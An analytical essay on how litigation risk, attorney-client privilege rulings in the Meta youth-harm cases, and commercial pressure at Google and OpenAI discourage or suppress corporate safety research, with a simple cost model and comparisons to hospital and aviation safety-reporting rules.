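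The four Meta documents date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023. Meta was already facing multidistrict litigation over the effects of social media on young people, in which one federal judge in California handles a large group of similar lawsuits. The company therefore had a duty to preserve evidence when its lawyers gave the advice.

Williams ruled on 23 October 2025, after reading the documents. She rejected two of the District's arguments before she reached the exception. She found that Meta's privilege log was inadequate, but that the company had not lost its privilege as a result. She also found that Meta kept its privilege even though its head of global affairs had denied in 2021 that the company would commission research and then "brush it under the carpet", because he had not revealed any legal advice. She assumed that the documents were privileged, as both sides seemed to agree.

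The judge sided with the District on the crime-fraud exception. She wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block," "button[] up," "limit," and "update" their research, and had done so to limit Meta's liability while it was a defendant. She found probable cause that Meta had "sought and heeded" this advice to obscure its liability, but added in a footnote that whether Meta in fact acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct was not before her. The quoted advice comes from researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, in messages whose accuracy Meta did not dispute.

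Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused on 5 January 2026 and gave it a week to turn over the documents, according to *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG* (2026) by MLex, a legal news service. She wrote that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

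On the day the documents were due, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled the opposite way in the federal litigation. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his ruling at length. Like Williams, Kang had read the messages privately, but he connected most of them to a Meta study called MYST and described them much more mildly.

| Documents | What Williams found in them | What Kang found in them |
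|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government enforcers could use it | Discussion of a possible change to the MYST proposal, which the researchers did not make in the end |
| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of lawsuits | At most, discussion with lawyers about redesigning MYST, with no mention of altering evidence |
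| 4 | Legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Several edits that lawyers suggested to a set of slides, which did change over time |

Kang let Meta keep the messages secret but ordered it to produce the versions of the study papers and slides from before and after the advice. If Meta failed to produce them, or if the earlier versions did not exist, "a fundamental premise" of his ruling would be gone. The plaintiffs could then ask for the messages again, as they could if the messages became public elsewhere.

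Three days later, on 15 January, the Los Angeles court that handles similar lawsuits under state law also refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business groups U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, quotes the ruling. According to the quoted passages, privilege protects a lawyer's advice about what research to do next, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs can tell a jury that the research changed, but they can't use the advice to show why.

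Parties usually cannot appeal a discovery order until the case ends, and by then the other side has read the documents. Meta therefore asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order directing a lower court to correct a mistake. In a 2024 case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, drug companies that had lost a crime-fraud ruling also sought mandamus, arguing that they had no other remedy.

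The D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition on 16 July 2026. Under the court's standard, as quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The denial leaves Williams's order in force but does not endorse it, because a judge who thought Williams was probably wrong could still have voted to deny the petition.

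### Why the judges disagreed

Kang held that advising a client to destroy evidence could fall under the exception, because California's rules of professional conduct forbid such advice and it may also be a crime. The plaintiffs had accused Meta's lawyers of advising spoliation. *Zubulake v UBS Warburg LLC*, a leading federal ruling from 2003, defines spoliation as destroying or significantly altering evidence, or failing to preserve it, when a lawsuit is pending or foreseeable. Kang found no spoliation because both the earlier and the later versions still existed. He wrote that there had been "no irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence".

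Berman, a lawyer who teaches at the University of Baltimore, supports this with the federal rule on lost electronic records, which allows sanctions only if a party loses information it should have kept and nobody can restore or replace it. Meta could produce the drafts. But it did not produce them until the dispute over the messages, so the plaintiffs got them only because they had learned of the lawyers' advice.

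Williams relied on older federal rulings in Washington, D.C., that extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", so she did not require anyone to have destroyed or hidden evidence. In her view, advising researchers to change their work to make Meta's liability harder to establish in court was misconduct of this kind. Kang noted that she had applied D.C. law, which is worded differently from the law he had to follow.

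The judges also had different evidence. Kang questioned both sides and considered sworn statements from the employees involved, who denied destroying or altering evidence. Meta told him that its lawyers had never advised those employees to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". The Los Angeles judge also looked at additional evidence, but Williams refused to consider Meta's further evidence when it asked her to reconsider.

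She would have done better to read it. Kang's record included the fact that the change to the MYST proposal never took effect, which matters to a finding that Meta probably "heeded" the advice, even if an interested employee's denial may be weak evidence. That fact would not necessarily have preserved Meta's privilege in Washington, because under D.C. law a client who uses legal advice to pursue a fraud loses the privilege even if the attempt fails.

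Williams added another reason in January. According to the business groups, she wrote that the messages, taken as true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud". This is the weakest part of her reasoning as they report it, because the exception requires that a message help someone commit a fraud, and a message can be evidence of a fraud without doing so. For this argument to work, the District would need to connect the advice to something Meta told the public, for example by showing that the company reassured parents with research from which lawyers had removed the unfavorable findings.

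Kang's approach leaves a larger gap for anyone concerned with the independence of research. A company that blocks a study creates no evidence to destroy, so it cannot commit spoliation. The same is true when a lawyer redesigns a survey of teenagers to leave out a troubling question. The advice that most affects what a company knows comes before there are any results, which makes it the easiest to keep secret under the California rulings.

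In a later order, on 18 May 2026, Kang applied the same approach to a slide deck that in-house lawyers had urged Meta to change. State attorneys general sought the lawyers' messages, again invoking the exception. Kang ordered Meta to produce the original deck but not the messages, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

### The case for protecting routine advice

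The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argued that Williams had put ordinary legal work at risk, because almost any advice about avoiding liability makes it harder for a future plaintiff to win. They wrote that if "obfuscating" liability counts as misconduct, all advice on legal risk could fall under the exception.

In their brief, the groups wrote that lawyers tell employees not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion. Lawyers also warn them that a note calling something "negligence" can become damaging evidence against the company, even if the writer didn't mean the word in its legal sense. The brief cites a guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". The groups predicted that companies unsure of their privilege would either stop asking lawyers for advice or tell staff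 to write less down, and that plaintiffs would threaten to expose legal advice to force settlements. They quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege was "little better than no privilege at all".

Lawyers for Civil Justice, which also supported Meta, objected that Williams had never identified an actual crime or fraud. In *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, the group said she had also ignored the safeguards in *Zolin*.

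Brian Schwalb, the District's attorney general, denied that this advice was routine. His office told Williams that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to block and alter research to "stymie law enforcement investigations". When Meta asked Williams to reconsider, Schwalb said she had ruled correctly and pointed out that several state attorneys general had been investigating the company (Hughes, 2025, *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says*).

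The business groups are right that "obfuscation" is too vague a test. A lawyer who deletes the word "negligence" from a slide makes the plaintiff's job harder, and nobody should lose the privilege for that. But their examples of routine advice concern how employees write and speak, and none involves a lawyer stopping a study or cutting a finding from one. A narrower rule could protect advice about wording but not advice meant to keep a company from learning or recording that its product harms children. Williams did not make this distinction, though the words "remove" and "block" suggest that some of the advice may have been the kind this rule would not protect.

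### Whether advice on research is legal advice at all

In these rulings, judges mostly assumed that the messages were privileged and considered whether Meta had lost the protection. Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the federal litigation, challenged that assumption in August 2026 during a trial of four states' claims against Meta. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, the former virtual reality researcher, to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that the lawyers' advice was privileged.

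Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar his testimony outright. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be "business advice" and "not protected", even when they involve risk. She said she would consider each communication separately, and she upheld Meta's claim of privilege over one exhibit because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

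This goes further than the crime-fraud exception, because a plaintiff who shows that advice was about business does not need to prove misconduct. It also conflicts with the Los Angeles ruling that advice on the direction of research is privileged. Gonzalez Rogers said that California's courts use a different standard from the federal courts, which look at a communication's primary purpose. She was speaking from the bench about one witness, so other judges may not follow her remarks.

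She also described a case in which a lawyer tells a researcher in a privileged message to change a report, and the company then publishes a revised version. Even if the lawyer's advice stayed secret, she explained, the researcher could still testify about what was in the original, unless that content was itself legal in nature.

### A reworded slide

Suppose a company faces lawsuits over teenagers' sleep. A researcher writes on a slide, "Our app makes sleep worse for one in five teens." A lawyer messages her that plaintiffs will show this sentence to a jury and suggests replacing it with "Some teens report using the app late at night." She makes the change, and the company's software keeps the first draft.

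Neither version of the slide becomes privileged just because a lawyer commented on it, so the plaintiffs should be able to get both. Whether they can also get the lawyer's message depends on the court. Under Williams's reasoning, they probably can, even though the first draft survives, because the lawyer wanted to limit liability in a pending lawsuit and the researcher did as the lawyer asked. Kang would order the company to produce both versions but let it withhold the message, as he did with the real slides. The Los Angeles court would also protect the message, as long as the company did not hide the first draft from the plaintiffs.

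The table shows how the answer changes if the company deletes the draft or if the lawyer stops the sleep study before it begins. The last column is the least certain, because none of the rulings quoted here deals with a study that a lawyer is known to have stopped.

| Court | Draft kept | Draft deleted | Study stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court (Williams) | Message probably disclosed | Message disclosed | Message probably disclosed |
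| Federal court in California (Kang) | Message secret, both drafts produced | Message probably disclosed | Message probably secret |
| Los Angeles court | Message secret, change open to comment | Message probably disclosed | Message probably secret |

Suppose the lawyer had a better objection and wrote that a survey can't show that the app causes poor sleep. Williams would have less reason to see misconduct, since the correction makes the slide more accurate. Gonzalez Rogers might well still order the company to disclose the message, because a comment on research methods is hardly legal advice. Disclosure would do the company little harm, since the message would help its case.

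A jury with both drafts but no message could see that "makes sleep worse" became "report using the app late at night", but not the lawyer's reason for the change. Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states in 2026 reportedly gives its auditor access only to non-privileged material, so the auditor may also see the two slides without an explanation.

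## How liability for knowing discourages research

A company usually pays more for a harm it knew about than for one it missed, and its own research is often the best proof that it knew. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage a study even if their advice about it would stay secret.

### What proof of knowledge adds

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger. To prove that it should have known, she needs outside science, which the company's experts will dispute. If an internal study found the danger, she can use it to show that the company knew, and she relies much less on outside science.

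Claims that a company failed to warn of known risks are especially important against social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects these companies from liability for what users post. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that this law and the First Amendment also bar claims over several features, including algorithms that promote addictive use. But she declined at that stage to bar claims that the companies failed to warn of known addiction risks from any feature, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A school district that cannot sue over an algorithm may therefore still be able to sue over the company's failure to warn of its risks, if it can show what the company knew.

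Whether a false statement is a mistake or a deception also depends on what the company knew. A company that wrongly tells parents its app is safe may have committed fraud if its researchers had reported the opposite. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false statements that a business makes knowingly and allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation.

Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, depend even more on the defendant's state of mind. A California jury can award them only for malice, oppression or fraud, all of which are hard to prove against a company that did not know of the danger.

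### When a study costs more than it is worth

A simple model shows how liability for knowing affects a company's decision to run a study. Suppose the study is worth V to the company because it would improve the product, but with probability q the results surface in court and add D to the damages. The company runs the study only if V > qD.

If V is $5 million, q is 0.2 and D is $50 million, the expected extra damages are $10 million. The study would cost the company $5 million on balance, so the company does not run it.

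Lawmakers could reverse this choice with a privilege for safety data, which would lower q. At q = 0.05, the expected damages would fall to $2.5 million and the study would be worth running. They could instead impose a penalty of $8 million for failing to study. The company would still lose $5 million by running the study, but that is less than the $8 million it would lose by skipping it. If regulators caught only half the companies that skipped the study, however, the expected penalty would be $4 million and the company would still skip it.

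The company's response to the findings also matters, because much of the extra liability comes from knowing about a harm and doing nothing. If the company could fix the problem for $2 million and thereby cut D to $10 million, it would gain $1 million by doing the research.

| Situation | Result of studying | Result of not studying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | –$5 million | 0 | Don't study |
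| Privilege lowers q to 0.05 | +$2.5 million | 0 | Study |
| Certain penalty of $8 million | –$5 million | –$8 million | Study |
| Fix costs $2 million and cuts D to $10 million | +$1 million | 0 | Study |

If the fix cost $20 million in lost advertising, the company would again be better off not knowing. Fear of liability should therefore most discourage research into harms that are expensive to fix, such as those from features that keep teenagers on an app. The model also leaves out the benefit to users. A study that would spare them $30 million of harm still fails the company's test if the company gains only $5 million.

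Ignorance protects companies less in practice than it does in the model. Many courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, and some treat a deliberate refusal to investigate as knowledge.

### Project Mercury

Meta stopped the best-known study in these lawsuits. Lawyers for school districts described it in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed in the federal litigation that November. The brief quotes internal documents that the plaintiffs chose to support their case.

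In late 2019, Meta researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, later code-named Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. They would combine surveys with app logs and data from participants' phones to measure the effects on well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and daily social life. Unlike Meta's Instagram surveys, the experiment could test cause and effect, and staff called it one of their first attempts to do so. They thought their design was much better than those of outside studies.

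In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether such bias could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies.

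Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the Mercury study because its method was flawed, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported. He also said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In posts quoted by LegalReader, he called Mercury a pilot and said it had found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after they quit. Researchers call this an expectation effect. According to Fast Company, Stone said that public studies had found the same thing and that the result showed nothing about the actual effect of using Facebook.

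This is a sound objection to the pilot. Participants know whether they have quit, so researchers cannot use a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups' beliefs similar at the start, but those beliefs can still affect people's answers later. Still, an expectation effect is a reason to improve a study. The researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected and then checked whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. If Meta had already made that comparison, publishing it would have helped the company.

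Academics and Meta staff ran a similar experiment in the 2020 election project, paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Hunt Allcott and colleagues published the results in 2025. They reported that leaving slightly improved people's emotional state, by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Participants' expectations could have affected these answers too. The main difference from Mercury, which Meta alone controlled, is that outside academics had a say over publication.

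The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered "No" for both. Mercury does not establish whether that answer was false, because the brief's account of the pilot gives neither the number of participants nor their ages. Meta's earlier research is better evidence against the answer. In 2018, the company matched survey responses from 20,000 American Facebook users to records of their behaviour, so it plainly knew how to look for a correlation.

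The Mercury case is evidence that a study can later be used against the company that ran it. Meta stopped after the pilot, but the plaintiffs still present the result as proof of what the company knew. None of the quoted documents shows that lawyers or fear of a lawsuit ended the project.

### Internal research in the 2026 trials

The first of the 2026 verdicts against Meta came in New Mexico in March. Jurors found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). They counted 75,000 violations of the Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). That penalty applies only to wilful violations,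 so the state had to prove Meta's state of mind to win it.

In August, the judge found that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. That brought the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal. The $567 million was based mainly on the cost of dealing with the harm, so doing less research would not have reduced it much. New Mexico's investigators had also posed as children on Meta's apps, which gave them evidence that did not depend on Meta's research.

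A day or so after the New Mexico verdict became public, a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors about MYST, the Meta study at the centre of Judge Kang's privilege ruling. According to the school districts' brief, MYST found no association between parents' supervision and teenagers' ability to control their social media use, which is awkward for Meta because it offers parental controls as a safeguard.

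Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that a jury found Meta and YouTube knew their platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors and failed to warn of the danger adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

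The finding about the companies' state of mind thus doubled the award, which is the closest thing to a direct measure of D in these cases. Three million dollars alone would hardly deter Meta, but thousands of people have brought similar claims. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said the verdict misrepresented YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

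Four states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. Their claims relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained in discovery, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). They argued that Meta's researchers had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image while the company publicly played down the risks.

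Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reported the deal covered 47 states. Published totals range from $17 billion to about $18 billion, and roughly 30% of the money depends on what TikTok and YouTube do. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

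Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court made no finding on what it knew. Rossini (2026) pointed out in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the settlement also cut short the public record, including evidence about how Meta's lawyers handled research on young users. Other settlements had a similar effect. The Breathitt school district in Kentucky settled with the companies in May, shortly before its trial, according to Boninger (2026) in *Taken for a Googley Ride*. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another young woman at the end of October, during jury selection in Los Angeles.

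### "Don't ask, don't tell"

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had returned as a contractor to work on safety, told the Oakland jury that he perceived the company's attitude towards users under 13, on Instagram in particular, as "Don't ask, don't tell", according to ABC7's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). Béjar said his own research had found "tens of thousands" of under-13s on Instagram, but that Meta had no goals or metrics for detecting them. Meta rejected the states' claims and said it requires users to be at least 13 and works to remove younger children.

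Béjar's phrase described Meta's attitude to children's ages and is not evidence of a general policy on research. But age is where the law rewards ignorance most directly. Under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, a service for a general audience needs a parent's consent once it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a company that never finds out a user's age may never have to get that consent.

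According to a 2020 Meta document quoted in the school districts' brief, the company's leaders decided not to build a classifier to identify children under 13. Another document from that year says Instagram's head opposed asking existing users for their ages because he considered it intrusive. His concern is reasonable, since checking ages means collecting more personal data. Not checking ages also left Meta knowing less about users who could create legal trouble.

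### Signs that companies have cut research

A lawyer at another technology company could easily take these cases as a warning. The school districts' brief spends about twelve pages on what Meta knew about harm, seven on TikTok, six on Snap and three on YouTube. Meta may have done more harm, and Haugen's disclosure had shown plaintiffs where to look. Still, the company whose research was best known supplied the most evidence against itself. Doing less research does not make a company safe either, since the plaintiffs accuse Snap of "willful blindness" as well as of knowing about harm.

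There is no good evidence yet that any company has cut its research because of the 2026 cases. The verdicts are less than a year old, and companies do not publish lists of studies they decided not to run. The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from Meta after Haugen's disclosure, when its lawyers tightened the rules on sensitive topics. The MYST study began in 2023 only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee objected to the study's catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting in a leak.

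But Meta kept asking difficult questions. In 2022, it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. MYST was designed to follow 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. Another study in 2023 asked 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries how much control they had over their use of Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 40% of the teenagers reported using Instagram without paying much attention to what they were doing.

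By 2023, Meta was defending itself against hundreds of lawsuits on this subject, so under the simple model it should have avoided such studies. Perhaps the studies were worth more to the company than outsiders assume, since users may eventually leave if they feel unable to control a feature. The managers who approved them may also have given little thought to damages that another department would have to deal with years later.

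The evidence that liability and leaks discourage publication is stronger. The plaintiffs say Meta never released the results of MYST or the 12-country survey. They also say it misreported its 2018 survey, which classed 3.1% of American Facebook users as having severe "problematic use" and another 55% as having a mild form. Meta published 3.1% as an upper bound for problematic use, which is defensible only if the term excludes the mild form. A larger 2019 survey, with revised questions and users from many countries, put the figure at 12.5%. The plaintiffs say Meta never published that result.

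A senior Meta data analyst defended this secrecy in a Tennessee trial that overlapped with the one in Oakland. He told jurors that Meta should not release its user research because a famous leak had shown him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The state had opened its case by arguing that Meta's employees had learned of harms through its research but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement. *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (Hall, 2026) describes how important Meta's documents were to the case.

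The analyst's concern was reasonable, because readers easily misunderstood the Instagram slides. But secrecy made the misunderstanding worse, because most people first read about the slides through a leak. Meta's response to the leak may also have discouraged its researchers. One who had worked on the Instagram research complained that the company's annotations were "throwing us under the bus".

### Protecting safety data from lawsuits

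Hospitals faced a similar problem long before social media companies did. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Doctors were reluctant to analyse their errors in writing because patients' lawyers could obtain the analysis.

Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can prepare an analysis of an error for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports and looks for patterns. Patients generally cannot obtain that analysis in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. This protection does not cover medical records or other information the hospital keeps separately. Under narrow conditions, a judge can also allow protected material to be used in a criminal case.

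An injured patient can still read her chart and question the nurses under oath, but she loses the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong, which may be the clearest one available. She may also lose its analysis of similar earlier errors. Courts have disagreed about which records are protected. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the federal act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents.

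The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. These figures show that hospitals use the system, but not how many injuries it has prevented.

Aviation relies more on protecting individuals. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to it, and NASA removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it gives the airline no general immunity from lawsuits. Injured passengers therefore lose little, although removing names makes it hard for them to trace a report to its author.

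Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and injured people have more to lose if those reports are withheld. In 1997, a federal court in Florida gave such reports limited protection from disclosure in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect such reports after a crash in Lexington. Federal law separately bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit. Plaintiffs can usually use the investigators' factual reports, so the law mainly excludes the board's conclusions about the cause.

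Technology companies would gain most from a broader rule called the self-critical analysis privilege, which protects an organisation's candid review of its own conduct. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington, D.C., let a hospital withhold the minutes of its staff reviews from a dead patient's estate. Many courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let a company withhold routine safety reviews from an injured crew member. The judges reasoned that companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

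The model helps to show why they were right to worry. With the original figures, the company runs the study only because of the privilege, so injured people lose no evidence they would otherwise have had. But if the study were worth $15 million to the company, it would run the study without a privilege. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 would then cost injured people an expected $7.5 million in damages and produce no new research. Meta ran dozens of studies without such a privilege, which suggests that a broad one would mostly protect research that companies already do. A broad privilege would also weaken companies' reason to act on bad results.

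The hospital rule also fits social media badly because the company's study may be the only record that connects many cases of harm. A patient's chart exists whether or not the hospital studies the error, but a teenager who sleeps badly because of an app has no such chart. If a similar law had covered Project Mercury, the plaintiffs might never have learned of its result.

### Requiring companies to study harm

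The opposite remedy is to penalize companies for not doing safety research. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law rewards manufacturers for not testing, because injured people then lack the scientific evidence they need to win in court. She proposed that if a manufacturer had skipped basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product caused the injury unless the company could show otherwise. This works like the penalty in the model, except that the money goes to injured people.

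Regulators can also order research. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to make a drug company study a suspected serious risk after a medicine goes on sale, and to seek fines if the company doesn't. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks every year, including risks to children and to mental well-being. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

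A company that is required to study its product still has reason to fear the results, so it may comply by running a study too small or too vague to find anything. A general order to "assess risks" makes this easy. A regulator would do better to specify the question, the minimum sample size and the outcome to measure, and to require the company to file its plan before collecting data. For Mercury, such an order could have required finishing the month-long experiment with a test for expectation effects. Orders this specific are expensive and would be hard to justify for small companies or minor risks.

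American lawmakers also face a constitutional obstacle. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The judges objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about speech. A requirement to measure how an app's night-time notifications affect teenagers' sleep might survive, because the company would have to report data, not judge what anyone had posted.

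## How commercial interests shape safety research at AI companies

Researchers at AI developers have complained less about lawyers than about the managers who approve papers, allocate computing power and set launch dates. These managers can usually influence research without altering findings, because a researcher without enough chips or time for an experiment gets a weaker result or none.

### Permission to publish

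Google had long checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets. In 2020 it added a review of "sensitive topics", Reuters reported that December, citing internal web pages and correspondence. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

Managers also stepped in shortly before publication. A senior manager at Google told researchers writing a paper on systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Google still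 had the warning in the draft, but the public never received it.

The best-known dispute came in November 2020, when Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru had written the paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They warned about the energy needed to train the models, the prejudice in text taken from the internet, and readers who mistake fluency for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine. Gebru set conditions and said that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google refused and told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

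Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, gave an academic reason for rejecting the paper. He wrote that the team had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that reviewers normally checked for confidential information and that researchers often submitted papers at the last minute.

Dean may have been right that the paper lacked citations, but a reviewer who finds citations missing usually asks for more, and removing the names of Google's employees would not have added any. The demand to remove them makes more sense if managers worried that Google would appear to endorse the paper's criticism. The paper passed academic peer review and appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

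Competition gave managers a stronger reason to hold papers back after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced stricter vetting of research papers and more bureaucracy. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017.

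Withholding papers about a model's weaknesses deprives the public of more safety knowledge than an embargo on a new training method, which mainly hurts competitors. Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that DeepMind's researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

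In the clearest case of a withheld safety paper, one person told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks such papers, and said it publishes them after giving the other company a chance to fix the flaw. DeepMind did this in 2023, before it tightened its rules. Its researchers and several academics found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages of its training data, told OpenAI in August and published in November.

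If the account of the blocked paper is right, DeepMind was protecting a competitor rather than itself, and it left ChatGPT's users uninformed. Few outsiders have the skill and computing power to find such flaws, so the public loses some of its best-equipped critics if AI developers stop examining one another's products in public. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff were also complaining about legally binding limits on what they could say.

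At OpenAI, the complaints come mostly from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, was interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was appropriate to publish. By his count, about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He gave no example of a paper that the communications or lobbying staff had changed. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial.

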